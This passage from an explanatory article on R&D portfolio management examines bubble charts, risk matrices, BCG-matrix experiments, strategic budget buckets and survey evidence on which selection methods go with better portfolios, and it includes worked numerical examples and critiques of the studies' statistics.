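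Managers couldn't tell whether a portfolio had the right balance unless it was extremely lopsided. A portfolio manager at Hewlett-Packard, the electronics company, wished for rules of thumb like those that stock investors have. A firm can create its own standard by setting a target share of spending for each kind of project, but the chart doesn't help it choose those targets.

Bubble charts can still reveal a serious problem. One manager told Cooper and colleagues that the firm's first chart showed half its projects in the wrong quadrants, including some big ones. By the end of the year, the firm had halved its list of projects. This shows that the chart influenced decisions, but not that the firm cut the right projects. Firms that rely mainly on bubble charts also tend to describe their portfolios as balanced.

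### Where the quadrants mislead

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed a similar display, the risk matrix, which sorts hazards by likelihood and severity and gives each cell of the grid a priority, such as low, medium or high. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

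Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains why. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, hazards with equal risk lie along a curve, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical lines. A hazard in a higher-rated cell can therefore be less serious than one in a lower-rated cell.

Bubble charts have the same problem, because a project's expected value before development costs is its reward multiplied by its chance of success. The table shows three invented projects on a chart with dividing lines at a reward of $5 million and a 50% chance of success.

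| Quadrant | Reward if the technology works ($ million) | Chance of technical success | Expected value before development costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Elephant | 3.75 | 37.5% | 1.41 |
| Oyster | 6.00 | 15% | 0.90 |
| Bread and Butter | 1.00 | 65% | 0.65 |

The White Elephant is worth the most, but its label suggests that managers should cut it. Cox found that this kind of error is most serious when likelihood falls as severity rises. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better results. R&D projects may often fit this pattern, since large rewards tend to come with low chances of success.

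Every Pearl does have a higher expected value, before development costs, than every White Elephant. But if projects were spread evenly over the chart, only one pair in eight would consist of a Pearl and a White Elephant, and managers couldn't rank the other pairs by label alone. The labels can also exaggerate small differences. Raising a project's reward from $4.9 million to $5.1 million and its chance of success from 49% to 51% turns it from a White Elephant into a Pearl, although its expected value rises by only $0.2 million.

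*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. The researchers found an error only after they added four invented hazards based on the pattern in the data. But within the low category, the highest risk was 1,000 times the lowest.

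Bubble charts are less vulnerable than risk matrices because they show each project's position as well as its quadrant. A firm could also replace the quadrant lines with curves of equal expected value. Managers would still need to compare that value with the cost of finishing each project, which a circle sized by one year's spending doesn't show.

### Do such displays improve choices?

The best-known experiments tested the BCG matrix, which sorts products by their market's growth rate and their market share relative to the leading competitor's. Products high on both are Stars, and products low on both are Dogs. Managers often take this to mean they should invest in Stars and not in Dogs.

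Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making*, tested whether this advice could mislead people. Between 1985 and 1990, they and their colleagues ran 27 sessions in six countries with 1,015 participants, mostly business students and middle managers. Each participant had to choose one of two investments to maximize a company's profits:

- A new way to make Digits, a Dog, would cost $1.5 million and save $500,000 a year for ten years. At the study's 12% discount rate, its NPV is about $1.3 million.
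- An advertising campaign for Sunbars, a Star, would cost $1.8 million. It would earn $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight. That adds up to only $1.5 million even before discounting, and the NPV is about −$0.8 million.

The researchers randomly gave participants a textbook description of the BCG matrix, an explanation of NPV, or no extra information.

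| Information given | Participants | Share who chose the losing investment |
|---|---|---|
| BCG matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
| None | 228 | 44.7% |
| NPV | 232 | 37.1% |

Seeing the matrix raised the share of bad choices by about 19 percentage points. Of all the participants who used the matrix in their reasoning, 86.8% chose the losing investment, compared with 15.3% of those who calculated profits. This larger gap is weaker evidence because participants chose which method to use, and those who calculated profits may have already been better at finance.

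Participants might also have used the matrix simply because the researchers handed it to them. To check this, Armstrong and Brodie gave 40 managers both the matrix and a profit-based method. Of these, 60% still chose the losing investment, compared with 62% of the 42 managers who received only the matrix.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the problem so that the matrix pointed to the wrong answer. The experiment could show only harm from using the matrix, so it can't support their advice to avoid matrix methods in all circumstances. In *Portfolio Planning Methods* (2004), a reply to a critic, Armstrong and Brodie agreed that their study was flawed and that managers probably misuse these methods.

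*Making tough decisions competently* (2016) reports a later experiment in which 150 people worked alone or in groups of four. The paper criticizes the design of the earlier studies, but its experiment also found that product portfolio planning methods led to poor decisions. In *The Customer Value/Mission (CV/M) Matrix*, Gomes and Knowles object that managers have always used such methods mainly as visual aids and ways to communicate, rather than to make decisions. If so, the experiments tested an unusual use of the matrix.

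The results apply only partly to bubble charts. The BCG matrix describes the existing product and omits the return on the new investment, but a bubble chart with NPV on one axis would have shown that the Sunbars campaign lost money. The more relevant danger is that managers will follow a label instead of the figures, since "Pearl" and "White Elephant" are no more neutral than "Star" and "Dog".

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, that compared ways of presenting the same information. Risk matrices were not always better than text. People understood the matrices better when the labels made clear that the steps on a scale were unequal, for example that each step meant a tenfold increase. Such labels would probably also help on a bubble chart whose rewards range from thousands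 of dollars to millions.

Killen (2013), in *Evaluation of project interdependency visualizations through decision scenario experimentation*, tested displays on a portfolio problem. Postgraduate students had 15 minutes to cut 10% from the budget of 26 fictional projects, many of which depended on others. They had to weigh these links against strategic fit and financial return, and one combination of cuts was best. Everyone received the same data, but Killen randomly assigned them one of three ways to see the links:

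- a network map, with arrows between circles that represented projects
- a grid that marked each pair of linked projects
- a table that listed each project's links as text

Of the 104 students with valid answers, 35% of those with the map found the best combination, compared with 27% with the grid and 17% with the table, though each group had only 30 to 37 students. By 2015, 480 students had completed the task. The map still led with 33%, but the grid, at 16%, did no better than the table, at 17%. Map users were not significantly more confident in their choices, so managers may not be able to tell from their own confidence which display helps them most.

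The students worked alone on a simplified problem, whereas a firm's managers usually decide as a group and can question the data. The experiment also tested how well people could see links between projects, which an ordinary risk-reward chart doesn't show. Killen's map used circle size to show the investment each project required, so a firm could try adding similar arrows to its bubble chart. With many projects, though, the arrows might make the chart too cluttered to read.

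## Dividing the budget into strategic buckets

A bubble chart can show that most of a firm's money goes to small, safe projects, but not how much should. With strategic buckets, managers decide this first by reserving a share of the budget for each kind of project. Projects then compete only with others of the same kind.

In *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?*, Cooper (2013) reports one executive's account of why a firm might need strategic buckets. The executive's firm had a long list of small projects it had to do, and after finishing them it had nothing left for bigger ones.

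### How firms set up the buckets

Cooper and colleagues assembled the full procedure from parts they saw at several firms. Senior managers start from the firm's strategy and decide how to split R&D spending along several dimensions, such as product line, project type, region, or strategic goal. Dow Corning and Eastman Chemical looked at how new the market and the technology were to the company. A unit of Exxon Chemicals sorted projects into six types by newness and gave each type a percentage of the budget. Rohde & Schwarz, a German electronics firm, used a scoring model to divide money among its product lines.

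Dividing the budget along several dimensions at once soon produces too many categories. Four product lines, five project types and three regions make 60 combinations, many of which would probably contain no projects. Managers therefore merge them into a few buckets, such as new products for lines A and B, or cost reductions for all lines.

Honeywell-AlliedSignal, an American industrial company, used a simpler split. Cooper and Edgett describe its three buckets, which managers pictured as the three-pointed Mercedes-Benz star:

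- fundamental research and platform projects, which might lead to breakthroughs or to technology that many products could share
- new products
- maintenance, which includes technical support and improvements to existing products

Managers then sort current projects into the buckets and compare actual spending with the targets. The table applies Honeywell-AlliedSignal's three buckets to invented figures for a firm with $20 million to spend.

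| Bucket | Target share | Target ($ million) | Current spending ($ million) | Change needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and platforms | 20% | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| New products | 50% | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Maintenance | 30% | 6 | 11 | −5 |

Finally, managers rank the projects within each bucket. This firm could immediately stop the weakest $5 million of maintenance work, or approve less new maintenance work until spending falls to the target.

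Cooper and colleagues met an executive who said the business would grow rapidly through product leadership, but most of its R&D money went to maintenance, modifications and product extensions.

Each bucket can have its own criteria, so a firm never has to compare a product fix with a new technology on the same scale. The six projects at Clay Products, for example, all came from its bucket for new products.

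A scoring model like Hoechst's, in which six of the 19 questions dealt with strategy, helps keep out projects that don't fit, but it doesn't control how the firm divides its spending. If every small upgrade fits the strategy well, the top of the list may still be all small upgrades.

A division of the Royal Bank of Canada used a compromise method. It ranked all its projects with a scoring model and drew a line where the budget ran out. It then added up the proposed spending for each of its 12 product groups and compared the totals with each group's strategy. If a large share was going to a group whose strategy was only to defend its position, managers dropped some of that group's projects and tried again. They needed several rounds to agree on a list.

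Cooper and colleagues thought this was easier than setting the shares first, which takes a lot of senior managers' time and requires them to divide money without considering specific projects. The bank's managers could see which projects they would lose before they committed to a split.

### What a reservation costs

Suppose a firm has $10 million and every project costs $2 million. Managers estimate that five short-term projects are worth $6 million, $5 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million, and that two long-term projects are worth $1.5 million and $1 million. If the firm ranks all seven together, it will fund only the short-term projects, which are worth an estimated $20 million in total.

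The next table shows what happens if the firm reserves money for long-term projects. The last three columns show the total if the short-term estimates are right but the long-term projects are worth two, three or four times their estimates. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Reserved for long-term projects | Projects funded | Total as estimated | Total if long-term value is 2× | Total if 3× | Total if 4× |
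|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 short-term | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 short-term, 1 long-term | 19.5 | 21 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 short-term, 2 long-term | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |

Reserving $4 million replaces short-term projects worth $5 million with long-term ones estimated at $2.5 million. This beats reserving nothing only if the long-term projects are worth more than twice their estimates. Reserving $2 million sacrifices much less value, because it displaces only the weakest short-term project. It beats reserving nothing if the better long-term project is worth at least a third more than its estimate, and it remains the best choice until long-term projects are worth three times their estimates. A firm should therefore compare several bucket sizes, since a small bucket may be worthwhile when a large one isn't.

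Managers could have two different reasons for accepting a lower estimated total. One is that they suspect the estimates are biased, perhaps because nobody counted the later projects that long-term research could make possible. The bucket then roughly corrects for that bias. If managers knew the size of the bias, they could correct the estimates directly. Doubling both long-term values and ranking all seven projects again would give $21 million, the same as the best reservation.

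Sometimes the bias comes from the calculation itself. Cooper describes a bold project that seems to be worth only $350,000 if the firm subtracts every cost in full, but has an ECV of $5.2 million. A firm that had been using the lower figure could correct the bias by calculating ECV instead, without reserving money for bold projects.

A bucket is more useful when managers suspect a bias but can't measure it, or don't trust a project's supporters to correct it. Supporters who exaggerate can move their project up the list within a bucket, but they can't take money from the other buckets. But managers may be wrong about the direction of the bias. The older studies of technical forecasts found that forecasters were too optimistic about difficult technology. If the two long-term projects were worth only half their estimates, reserving $4 million would cost the firm $3.75 million.

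The other reason for a bucket is to serve a goal that the estimates leave out, such as having something new to sell in eight years or keeping a team of skilled researchers together. The estimates may then be accurate, and the firm pays $2.5 million for the goal. It has to judge whether the goal is worth that much, whereas a firm that uses a bucket to correct a bias can check whether the bias exists by comparing its past forecasts with results for long and short projects. Some philanthropic funders also split their budgets, by worldview or by cause.

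### What the theory predicts

*A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* (Chao and Kavadias, 2008) models a firm that divides its budget between incremental and radical innovation. In the model, the right balance depends on how much time the firm commits and on two features of its environment, which push the balance in opposite directions.

**Complexity** is the number of unknown links among the technical and market factors that determine how well a product performs. More complexity favors radical innovation. A likely reason is that when many parts affect each other, improving them one at a time can leave a firm with a design that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better.

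**Instability** is the chance that the relationship between a product's design and its performance will change. More instability favors incremental innovation, probably because radical work takes longer and the relationship may change before the work produces returns.

Many firms have both complex products and fast-changing markets. An electronics maker may sell products with thousands of interacting parts in a market that shifts within months, so it would have to know which effect was stronger. The paper's *Electronic Companion* contains proofs and a simulation design, but neither tests whether firms that follow the advice do better. The model is most useful as a warning against copying another industry's budget split.

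Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias (2015), in *Strategic Resource Allocation*, asked who should decide how much money a project gets. They assumed that project managers know more about a project than senior managers do, and that project managers suffer some penalty if it fails. Senior managers can set the amount themselves (a top-down process) or let project managers decide (a bottom-up process). The researchers varied the size of the penalty, the difficulty of the project and the gap between what the two groups know.

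Neither process was always best. Delegating worked better for more challenging projects, where detailed knowledge matters more. Larger penalties could lead the firm to attempt less and miss profitable projects, but penalties also made strategic buckets effective. Under the right conditions, buckets could produce the funding amounts the firm would choose if senior managers knew everything project managers know.

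*Use Strategic Buckets*, a Darden School of Business article about this research, explains that senior managers define the buckets and decide how much money each gets, because they understand the strategy. Project managers then sort the projects into them, because they understand the details. This sorting gives senior managers new information, but only if project managers do it honestly.

An invented example, much simpler than the model, shows how a penalty can encourage honesty. A firm has one bucket for projects that should produce sales within two years and another for long-term projects. A manager has a long-term project with a 10% chance of early sales. If the manager calls it short-term, it will certainly get funding. In the long-term bucket, it has a 60% chance of funding and then a 50% chance of meeting that bucket's goal. Running a project is worth 3 points to the manager, and missing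 the bucket's goal costs P points. The manager's expected gain is:

- 3 − 0.9P for calling the project short-term
- 0.6 × (3 − 0.5P), or 1.8 − 0.3P, for calling it long-term

Without a penalty, the manager gains more by mislabeling the project. Labeling it honestly becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 2 points. But if the penalty exceeds 6, the manager would lose by proposing the project under either label, and so will not propose it. A penalty has to be large enough to discourage false labels but small enough that people still propose risky projects.

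In the Darden article, Hutchison-Krupat goes further and says that every large organization pursuing innovation should use some form of strategic buckets, ideally with a high tolerance for failure. The model supports each claim only under certain conditions. No single process was best in the model, and its use of buckets depends on managers having something to lose.

The article also describes a chemical company it calls Alpha, which had two years before it could make a new material in large quantities. Health care professionals seemed ideal customers, but regulation would delay sales to them. Other customers would buy sooner but might not appreciate the material's advantages. Alpha created one bucket for short-term revenue and another for long-term sales, then ranked the options within each. If it had scored every option on a mixture of goals, it might have neglected the long-term goal,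 or its staff might have misrepresented that goal to get long-term options approved. The example illustrates the procedure, but it isn't evidence that buckets work because it includes no results from Alpha's choice.

### The 70-20-10 rule and other ways to set shares

The best-known split is 70-20-10, with 70% of innovation effort going to improving existing products for existing customers, 20% to expanding into nearby markets and 10% to entirely new offerings. Two consultants, Nagji and Tuff (2012), proposed it in *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio*, a Harvard Business Review article. Among the industrial, technology and consumer goods companies they examined, those with roughly this split tended to have price-earnings ratios 10% to 20% above their peers'.

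This is weak evidence that the split makes companies more successful. The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its annual earnings per share, so it can rise because earnings fall. Suppose a company's shares cost $100 and it earns $5 per share, a ratio of 20. If it spends more on long-term research, its earnings might drop to $4.50 per share, but the share price may stay at $100 if investors expect the research only to earn back its cost. The ratio would then be 22.2, a premium of 11%, although the company would be worth no more than before. Companies that investors already expect to grow may also find it easier to pay for bold projects.

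Nagji and Tuff also reported that long-term returns were roughly the reverse of the spending, with about 70% coming from entirely new offerings and only 10% from improvements to existing products. On those figures, a dollar spent on new offerings returned 49 times as much as a dollar spent on improvements. If additional spending earned similar returns, these companies should have been spending far more than 10% on new offerings. But a few very large successes probably account for much of the difference, and a company can't get more of them simply by spending more. Either way, the return figures don't show that 70-20-10 is the best split. Nagji and Tuff presented it as a starting point and expected the right split to vary between industries and companies.

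Cooper and Sommer suggest a different benchmark for portfolio reviews. They would compare a firm's spending by project type with the average that Cooper and Kleinschmidt found in a 2021 study of member firms of the Innovation Research Interchange (formerly the Industrial Research Institute). This comparison can alert managers to an unusual split, but the average is a doubtful target because the same firms rated their ability to pick the right projects and allocate resources at only 4 out of 10.

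Cooper reports that between the 1990s and the 2000s the typical portfolio gained many more small improvements and had fewer true innovations. Cooper considers this harmful and partly blames financial ranking. If that's right, a firm that copied the average split of spending would be repeating a mistake. Some of the change may have been reasonable, though, since products in mature markets often need improving more than replacing.

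Cooper says there is "no magic answer" and advises managers to start from their current split, then decide which shares should grow or shrink. The chief technology officer of Emerson Electric, which uses buckets, expected executives to know roughly what the split should be once they saw the current one. Starting from the current split is practical, but it makes it easy for managers to keep last year's shares with minor changes.

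Bargaining is another risk. BASF's crop protection division adopted buckets because it had too many little projects and too few valuable ones. Its management team sets the shares in advance, which Cooper thinks makes it harder for individual managers to distort them. But managers can still bargain over the shares within the team, and over the definitions of the buckets. BASF has five:

- fundamental research
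- truly new products
- projects to protect market share
- projects to increase market share
- products for world markets

The last three of the five buckets all extend the sales of existing products, so a team that started with equal shares would give existing products 60% of the money. If the team merged those three buckets into one before dividing the money equally, existing products would get 33%.

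### False labels and lost projects

Even when a bucket's size is fixed, managers can defeat its purpose by relabeling projects. In the earlier example, suppose the supporters of the $3 million short-term project relabel it as long-term. It then ranks first in the $4 million bucket, and the $1 million long-term project loses its funding. The estimated total rises from $17.5 million to $19.5 million, so the change looks like an improvement. If the supporters of the $2 million short-term project do the same, the firm will fund the same five projects it would have funded without buckets, while reporting that 40% of its budget goes to long-term work.

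A penalty for missing the bucket's goal helps only if managers eventually check whether projects have met it, and they may not be able to check a long-term project for years. In the meantime, a firm could define the buckets by facts that are harder to dispute, such as the expected launch date or whether the firm already sells to the intended customers. It could also have someone outside the project team check that each project is in the right bucket. BASF's separate buckets for protecting and increasing market share would be hard to police, because a better product can do both.

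A bucket may also have too few good projects to use its money. Cooper's short-term remedy is to cut that bucket's allocation, and his longer-term remedy is to keep the target and search harder for ideas. Managers can see from an empty bucket which kind of project nobody is proposing, which they can't see from a ranking. But a firm that always postpones the cut will end up funding weak projects to meet the bucket's target percentage.

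The opposite problem occurs when a good project goes unfunded because its bucket is full. Clay Products, for example, had no room for Drilling Fluid in its budget for new products. With another $0.8 million a quarter, the company could have replaced Cosmetic Grade with Drilling Fluid and gained $5 million in NPV. If taking that money from another bucket would have lost less than $5 million in NPV, moving it would have increased the value of the whole portfolio. Managers could look for such cases at each portfolio review by comparing the best projects rejected from each bucket with the weakest ones funded in the others.

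Small buckets can also leave money unspent. If the firm in the earlier example reserved $3 million for long-term work, it could fund one long-term project and three short-term ones. Each bucket would have $1 million left over, too little for another project, but the combined $2 million would be enough for one. The estimated total would be $16.5 million, less than if the firm reserved either $2 million or $4 million.

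The obvious remedy, letting money move freely between buckets, may make a firm's judgments of its own projects less reliable. *Three Essays on New Product Development* (Nikpayam, 2022) uses a model to explain why competition from outside projects can have this effect. If every project can compete for all the money, each team is less likely to get funding, so it has less reason to investigate its project carefully.

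In the model, the firm may do best by committing some money to each kind of project and keeping the rest flexible. A firm with $20 million might put $16 million into buckets and hold back $4 million for the best projects left unfunded. The right proportions depend on how risky and promising the projects are, how reliable the teams' information is, and how hard it is to motivate the teams to collect it. Nikpayam's buckets separate internal projects from external ones, so the result may not apply to buckets for short-term and long-term projects, particularly if the same team works on both.

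## Survey evidence on which methods go with better portfolios

The case for strategic buckets comes mostly from theory and from executives' accounts. Two surveys, one in North America in the 1990s and one in Australia in 2005, allow a broader comparison of buckets, scoring models, bubble charts and financial figures. Managers at many firms reported which methods they used and how good their portfolios were. In both surveys, managers at firms that relied mainly on financial figures tended to rate their portfolios as weaker.

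### The North American study

Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt reported the North American survey in several papers, including *R & D portfolio management best practices* (1997). The Industrial Research Institute helped them design and run the survey. *New product portfolio management* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1999) reports a sample of 205 American companies. According to Menke, these companies were members of the institute, so the sample probably contains more firms with established R&D departments than a random sample would.

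The researchers asked which of five kinds of method each firm used and which one was dominant, meaning it weighed most in the firm's portfolio decisions. The only kind not yet described is the checklist, a set of yes-or-no questions. A project needs a certain number of yeses to go ahead. The first two columns below are from Cooper and Edgett. The third is calculated from them, assuming that every firm uses its dominant method.

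| Method | Firms using it | Firms naming it as dominant | Share of users for whom it is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial figures | 77.3% | 40.4% | 52% |
| Strategic methods, such as buckets | 64.8% | 26.6% | 41% |
| Bubble charts | 40.6% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Scoring models | 37.9% | 18.3% | 48% |
| Checklists | 17.5% | 2.7% | 15% |

Bubble charts and scoring models were about equally common, but firms with scoring models were more than twice as likely to make them their dominant method. This fits managers' complaint that charts are hard to turn into decisions.

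Most firms combined several methods. About 62% of the firms that did not name financial figures as dominant still used them. The study therefore compares firms that give financial figures the most weight with firms that give more weight to something else, rather than firms that calculate NPV with firms that don't.

Each firm also rated its own portfolio from 1 to 5 on six measures. *Project portfolio management for product innovation* (Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt, 2008) used the same measures in Australia. The table lists the measures in shortened form with the average Australian ratings, which were nearly identical to the North American ones.

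| Measure | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 5 means | Australian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects fit the strategy | Many are off strategy, or the firm has none | Projects are on strategy | 3.8 |
| Projects have high value | Many are poor or mediocre | All are valuable to the business | 3.3 |
| Spending reflects the strategy | Spending is inconsistent with it | Spending is consistent with it | 3.2 |
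| Projects finish on time | They are slow and late | They are on time | 3.0 |
| The portfolio is balanced | It is skewed | The balance is excellent | 2.9 |
| The number of projects is right | The firm is spread far too thin | The number suits its resources | 2.6 |

Firms that relied mainly on financial figures fared worst. Cooper and Edgett write that these firms' portfolios were unbalanced, contained lower-value projects and lacked strategic fit. Firms that relied on strategic methods or bubble charts reported good strategic fit and balance. Scoring models seemed best for choosing high-value projects and were also associated with good balance. *Portfolio management for new product development*, another article on the survey, also reports that financial methods gave the worst results overall, although they were the most popular.

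These descriptions rank the methods but don't show how far apart they were. The group sizes give some idea of how large a gap would have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation. Financial figures were dominant in about 83 firms, strategic methods in 55, scoring models in 38 and bubble charts in 17. In the Australian survey, the ratings on each measure had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the North American ratings varied as much, a gap of less than about 0.4 points between the financial group and the strategic or scoring group could easily be due to chance, as could a gap of less than about 0.55 points between the financial group and the bubble-chart group.

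Comparing the financial group with the other four on all six measures takes 24 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance. The broad result that the financial group came last is less likely to be due to chance. There is much less evidence for finer distinctions, such as whether scoring models or buckets lead to more valuable projects.

### The Australian survey

Killen and colleagues sent an 88-question survey to 166 organizations that developed new products, and 60 replied. They came from 21 industries and were evenly split between those that mainly made physical products and those that mainly offered services. The researchers expected each kind of method to deliver what it was designed for: financial methods would go with more valuable projects, strategic methods with better strategic fit, and bubble charts and similar maps with better balance.

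They tested this on the six measures above and four new ones, which measured whether a firm's new products built on its existing technology, brought in new technology, opened new markets, or took it into "new product arenas". The table lists the statistically significant links.

| Method | Firms using it | Better ratings for | Worse ratings for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 77% | Spending that reflects strategy | Entering new product arenas |
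| Strategic | 56% | Strategic fit, spending that reflects strategy, value, balance, new technology, new markets | None |
| Bubble charts and other maps | 25% | Strategic fit, value, balance, existing technology | None |

The results for strategic methods and maps matched the researchers' expectations, but firms that used financial methods did not report more valuable projects. Firms with weak portfolio ratings were also more likely than firms with strong ratings to use financial methods as their main method.

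The survey found no link between financial methods and portfolio value, but it can't rule out that these methods help firms choose more valuable projects. If 77% of 60 firms used them, only 14 did not. With so few firms for comparison, the survey would miss a true half-point difference in value about two times in three.

The two links for financial methods are also fragile. The researchers tested these methods against ten measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the measures were independent, a method unrelated to any of them would still show at least two links about 9% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the six links for strategic methods.

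Killen and colleagues suggest that standard financial methods undervalue opportunities in new product areas. It is also plausible that staying in a familiar market leads a firm to use financial methods, because it has better sales data and so more reason to trust a financial forecast.

### Do better ratings mean better products?

The North American researchers assumed that a highly rated portfolio leads to successful products. The Australian survey tested this assumption by having firms report what share of their launched products had succeeded by their own criteria. That share averaged 81% for the fifth of firms with the highest portfolio ratings, 40% for the fifth with the lowest, and 59% across all firms. The correlation between portfolio ratings and success was 0.63.

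That is a strong correlation, although each extreme group has only about 12 firms. With 60 firms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.76.

However, portfolio ratings did not correlate significantly with the revenue or profit that firms earned from new products. Both results can hold because a high success rate need not mean high earnings. Suppose one firm launches ten small upgrades, and eight of them earn $1 million each. Another launches ten bold products, and three of them earn $10 million each. The first firm has a higher success rate (80% versus 30%) but earns less ($8 million versus $30 million). If managers think a good portfolio is one with few failures, their ratings will follow the success rate.

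The revenue and profit measures are also flawed. Firms reported the share of their revenue and profit that came from products launched in the past three years, which averaged about a quarter. This share depends partly on how older products are doing. A firm with $20 million in sales from new products and $80 million from old ones gets 20% of its revenue from new products. If sales of the old products fall to $40 million, the share rises to 33%, even though the new products are selling no better.

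Differences between industries could hide a link too. Makers of physical products got 28% of their profit from new products, compared with 13% for service firms. With 60 firms, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 would not have been significant. So the survey doesn't rule out a financial benefit from good portfolio management. But the only outcome that correlated with the ratings was one that firms judged by their own standards.

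Menke measures performance by share price, which managers can't influence with a generous rating. The share prices of companies with excellent portfolio management rose more than the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones pharmaceutical index. This would be good evidence if the companies were chosen before the period began. If not, they may have earned their reputation for good management partly because they were doing well. The comparison also treats portfolio management as a whole, so it can't show which method was responsible.

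### Which findings held up

The two surveys agree on most points.

| Finding | North America | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Financial figures are the most widely used method | Yes | Yes |
| Relying mainly on them goes with lower portfolio ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic methods go with better strategic fit and balance | Yes | Yes |
| Bubble charts go with better strategic fit and balance | Yes | Yes |
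| Scoring models go with more valuable projects | Yes | No link reported |
| Firms rate themselves lowest on having the right number of projects | Yes | Yes |

Few Australian firms used scoring models, which may be why the result for them did not reappear. Scoring models were less common than maps, so at most 15 firms used them.

The surveys differ on whether financial methods harm strategic fit. In North America, firms that relied mainly on financial figures had projects that lacked strategic fit. In Australia, firms that used financial methods said their spending reflected their strategy better. Both could be true if NPV is useful as one method among several but harmful as the main one. The Australian result could also be due to chance, since it was one of only two links the survey found between financial methods and portfolio outcomes.

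Neither survey found a remedy for having too many projects. *Dynamic Capabilities* (Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt, 2007), a review of research on portfolio management, reports that no study had linked any method to having the right number of projects. This makes sense, because even a perfect ranking would not have helped Acme if its managers still approved more projects than they could staff.

Later surveys confirm that firms find project selection difficult, but they add little about which method to use. Cooper and Sommer cite a 2003 study by the American Productivity and Quality Center, a benchmarking organization, and a 2012 study by Cooper and Edgett. Many firms in these studies had no method for setting priorities or no portfolio management system, and many had too few valuable projects. The Innovation Research Interchange's members gave their low self-ratings in 2021, more than two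 decades after the first survey. These studies don't show whether firms have improved, because their questions differed.

The surveys are also less independent than their number suggests. Kleinschmidt worked on both the North American and the Australian surveys, and the Australian team reused some of the earlier questions. That made the results easy to compare, but any fault in those questions would affect both surveys. Cooper and Kleinschmidt also ran the 2021 study and co-wrote *Strategies to Improve Portfolio Management of New Products* (Cooper, Desai and colleagues, 2024), which covers a study of practices and outcomes by the same institute.

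### One manager rates everything

In both surveys, the same people described a firm's methods and rated its portfolio. Managers who are happy at work may rate everything more generously than frustrated managers do, so the ratings can be correlated even if a firm's methods and the quality of its portfolio are unrelated.

A manager's general mood could explain part of the link between portfolio ratings and product success in Australia. If mood has a correlation of 0.6 with each rating, and nothing else connects them, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Mood probably exaggerates the link, but to produce all of the observed 0.63 it would need a very strong correlation with each rating, about 0.79.

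Mood is a less convincing explanation for the poor showing of financial methods, because whether a firm relies mainly on NPV is a fairly plain fact that a gloomy manager has no obvious reason to get wrong. It may matter more that firms relying on financial methods might give lower ratings to equally good portfolios. A firm that calculates NPV for every project can see which ones are mediocre. A firm that relies on a bubble chart or a strategy discussion may never put a number on its weak projects, so its managers can believe they have few.

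Researchers could check this by asking someone else about the results. For example, the head of R&D could describe the method, and the finance department could report the actual profit from every product launched over the next five years.

### Measures that favor certain methods

Two of the six measures concern strategic fit. A firm that divides its budget according to its strategy will almost certainly report that its spending reflects the strategy, which shows that the firm carried out its plan but not that the plan was good.

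The effect on the overall comparison could be sizable. Suppose firms that use strategic buckets rate themselves half a point higher than firms that rely on financial methods on the two measures of strategic fit, and the same on the other four. Their average over all six will be about 0.17 points higher, even though their projects are no more valuable, no better balanced and no more likely to finish on time.

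The measure of balance favors bubble charts in a similar way, since the charts display balance. Managers who look at one regularly may correct an unbalanced portfolio, or they may only feel more confident that theirs is balanced. The experiments on the BCG matrix showed that a persuasive display can mislead people.

The North American firms that relied on financial methods reported less valuable projects than other firms did. This is the most damaging result for financial ranking, because firms use it to pick projects with high returns, so the measure of value should favor it. Cooper and Edgett blame unreliable forecasts rather than the methods themselves, and Killen and colleagues give a similar explanation, but neither survey measured how accurate the firms' forecasts were.

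### Careful firms and careless ones

A firm that has never thought much about how to choose projects will probably still have an NPV for each one, because the business case requires it. When a survey asks such a firm for its dominant method, "financial" is the natural answer. A scoring model takes deliberate effort, because someone has to choose the criteria and persuade managers to fill in the ratings. The financial group may therefore contain more firms with no real process than the scoring group does.

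An invented example shows how this could produce the survey results. Suppose firms with a careful process rate their portfolios at 3.5 on average and firms without one at 2.9, whatever method they use. If half of the firms using financial methods lack a careful process, their average is 3.2. If only one in six of the firms using scoring methods lacks one, their average is 3.4. The firms using financial methods look worse by 0.2 points, although the method makes no difference. If a careful process raised ratings by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the gap would be 0.4 points.

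The North American results suggest that care in managing a portfolio matters a great deal. *New product portfolio management* sorts firms into four groups: Cowboys, Crossroads, Duds and Benchmark businesses. The Benchmark businesses had the best portfolios. They applied clear, formal procedures to every project, with management's support. They also relied less on financial methods and more on strategic ones.

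The way the firms were sorted weakens this result, however. The researchers grouped firms by what management thought of their portfolio management, then compared how the groups rated their portfolios. Managers who approve of their method are likely to approve of the projects it selects, so the Benchmark businesses would probably have rated their portfolios higher even if their methods were no better.

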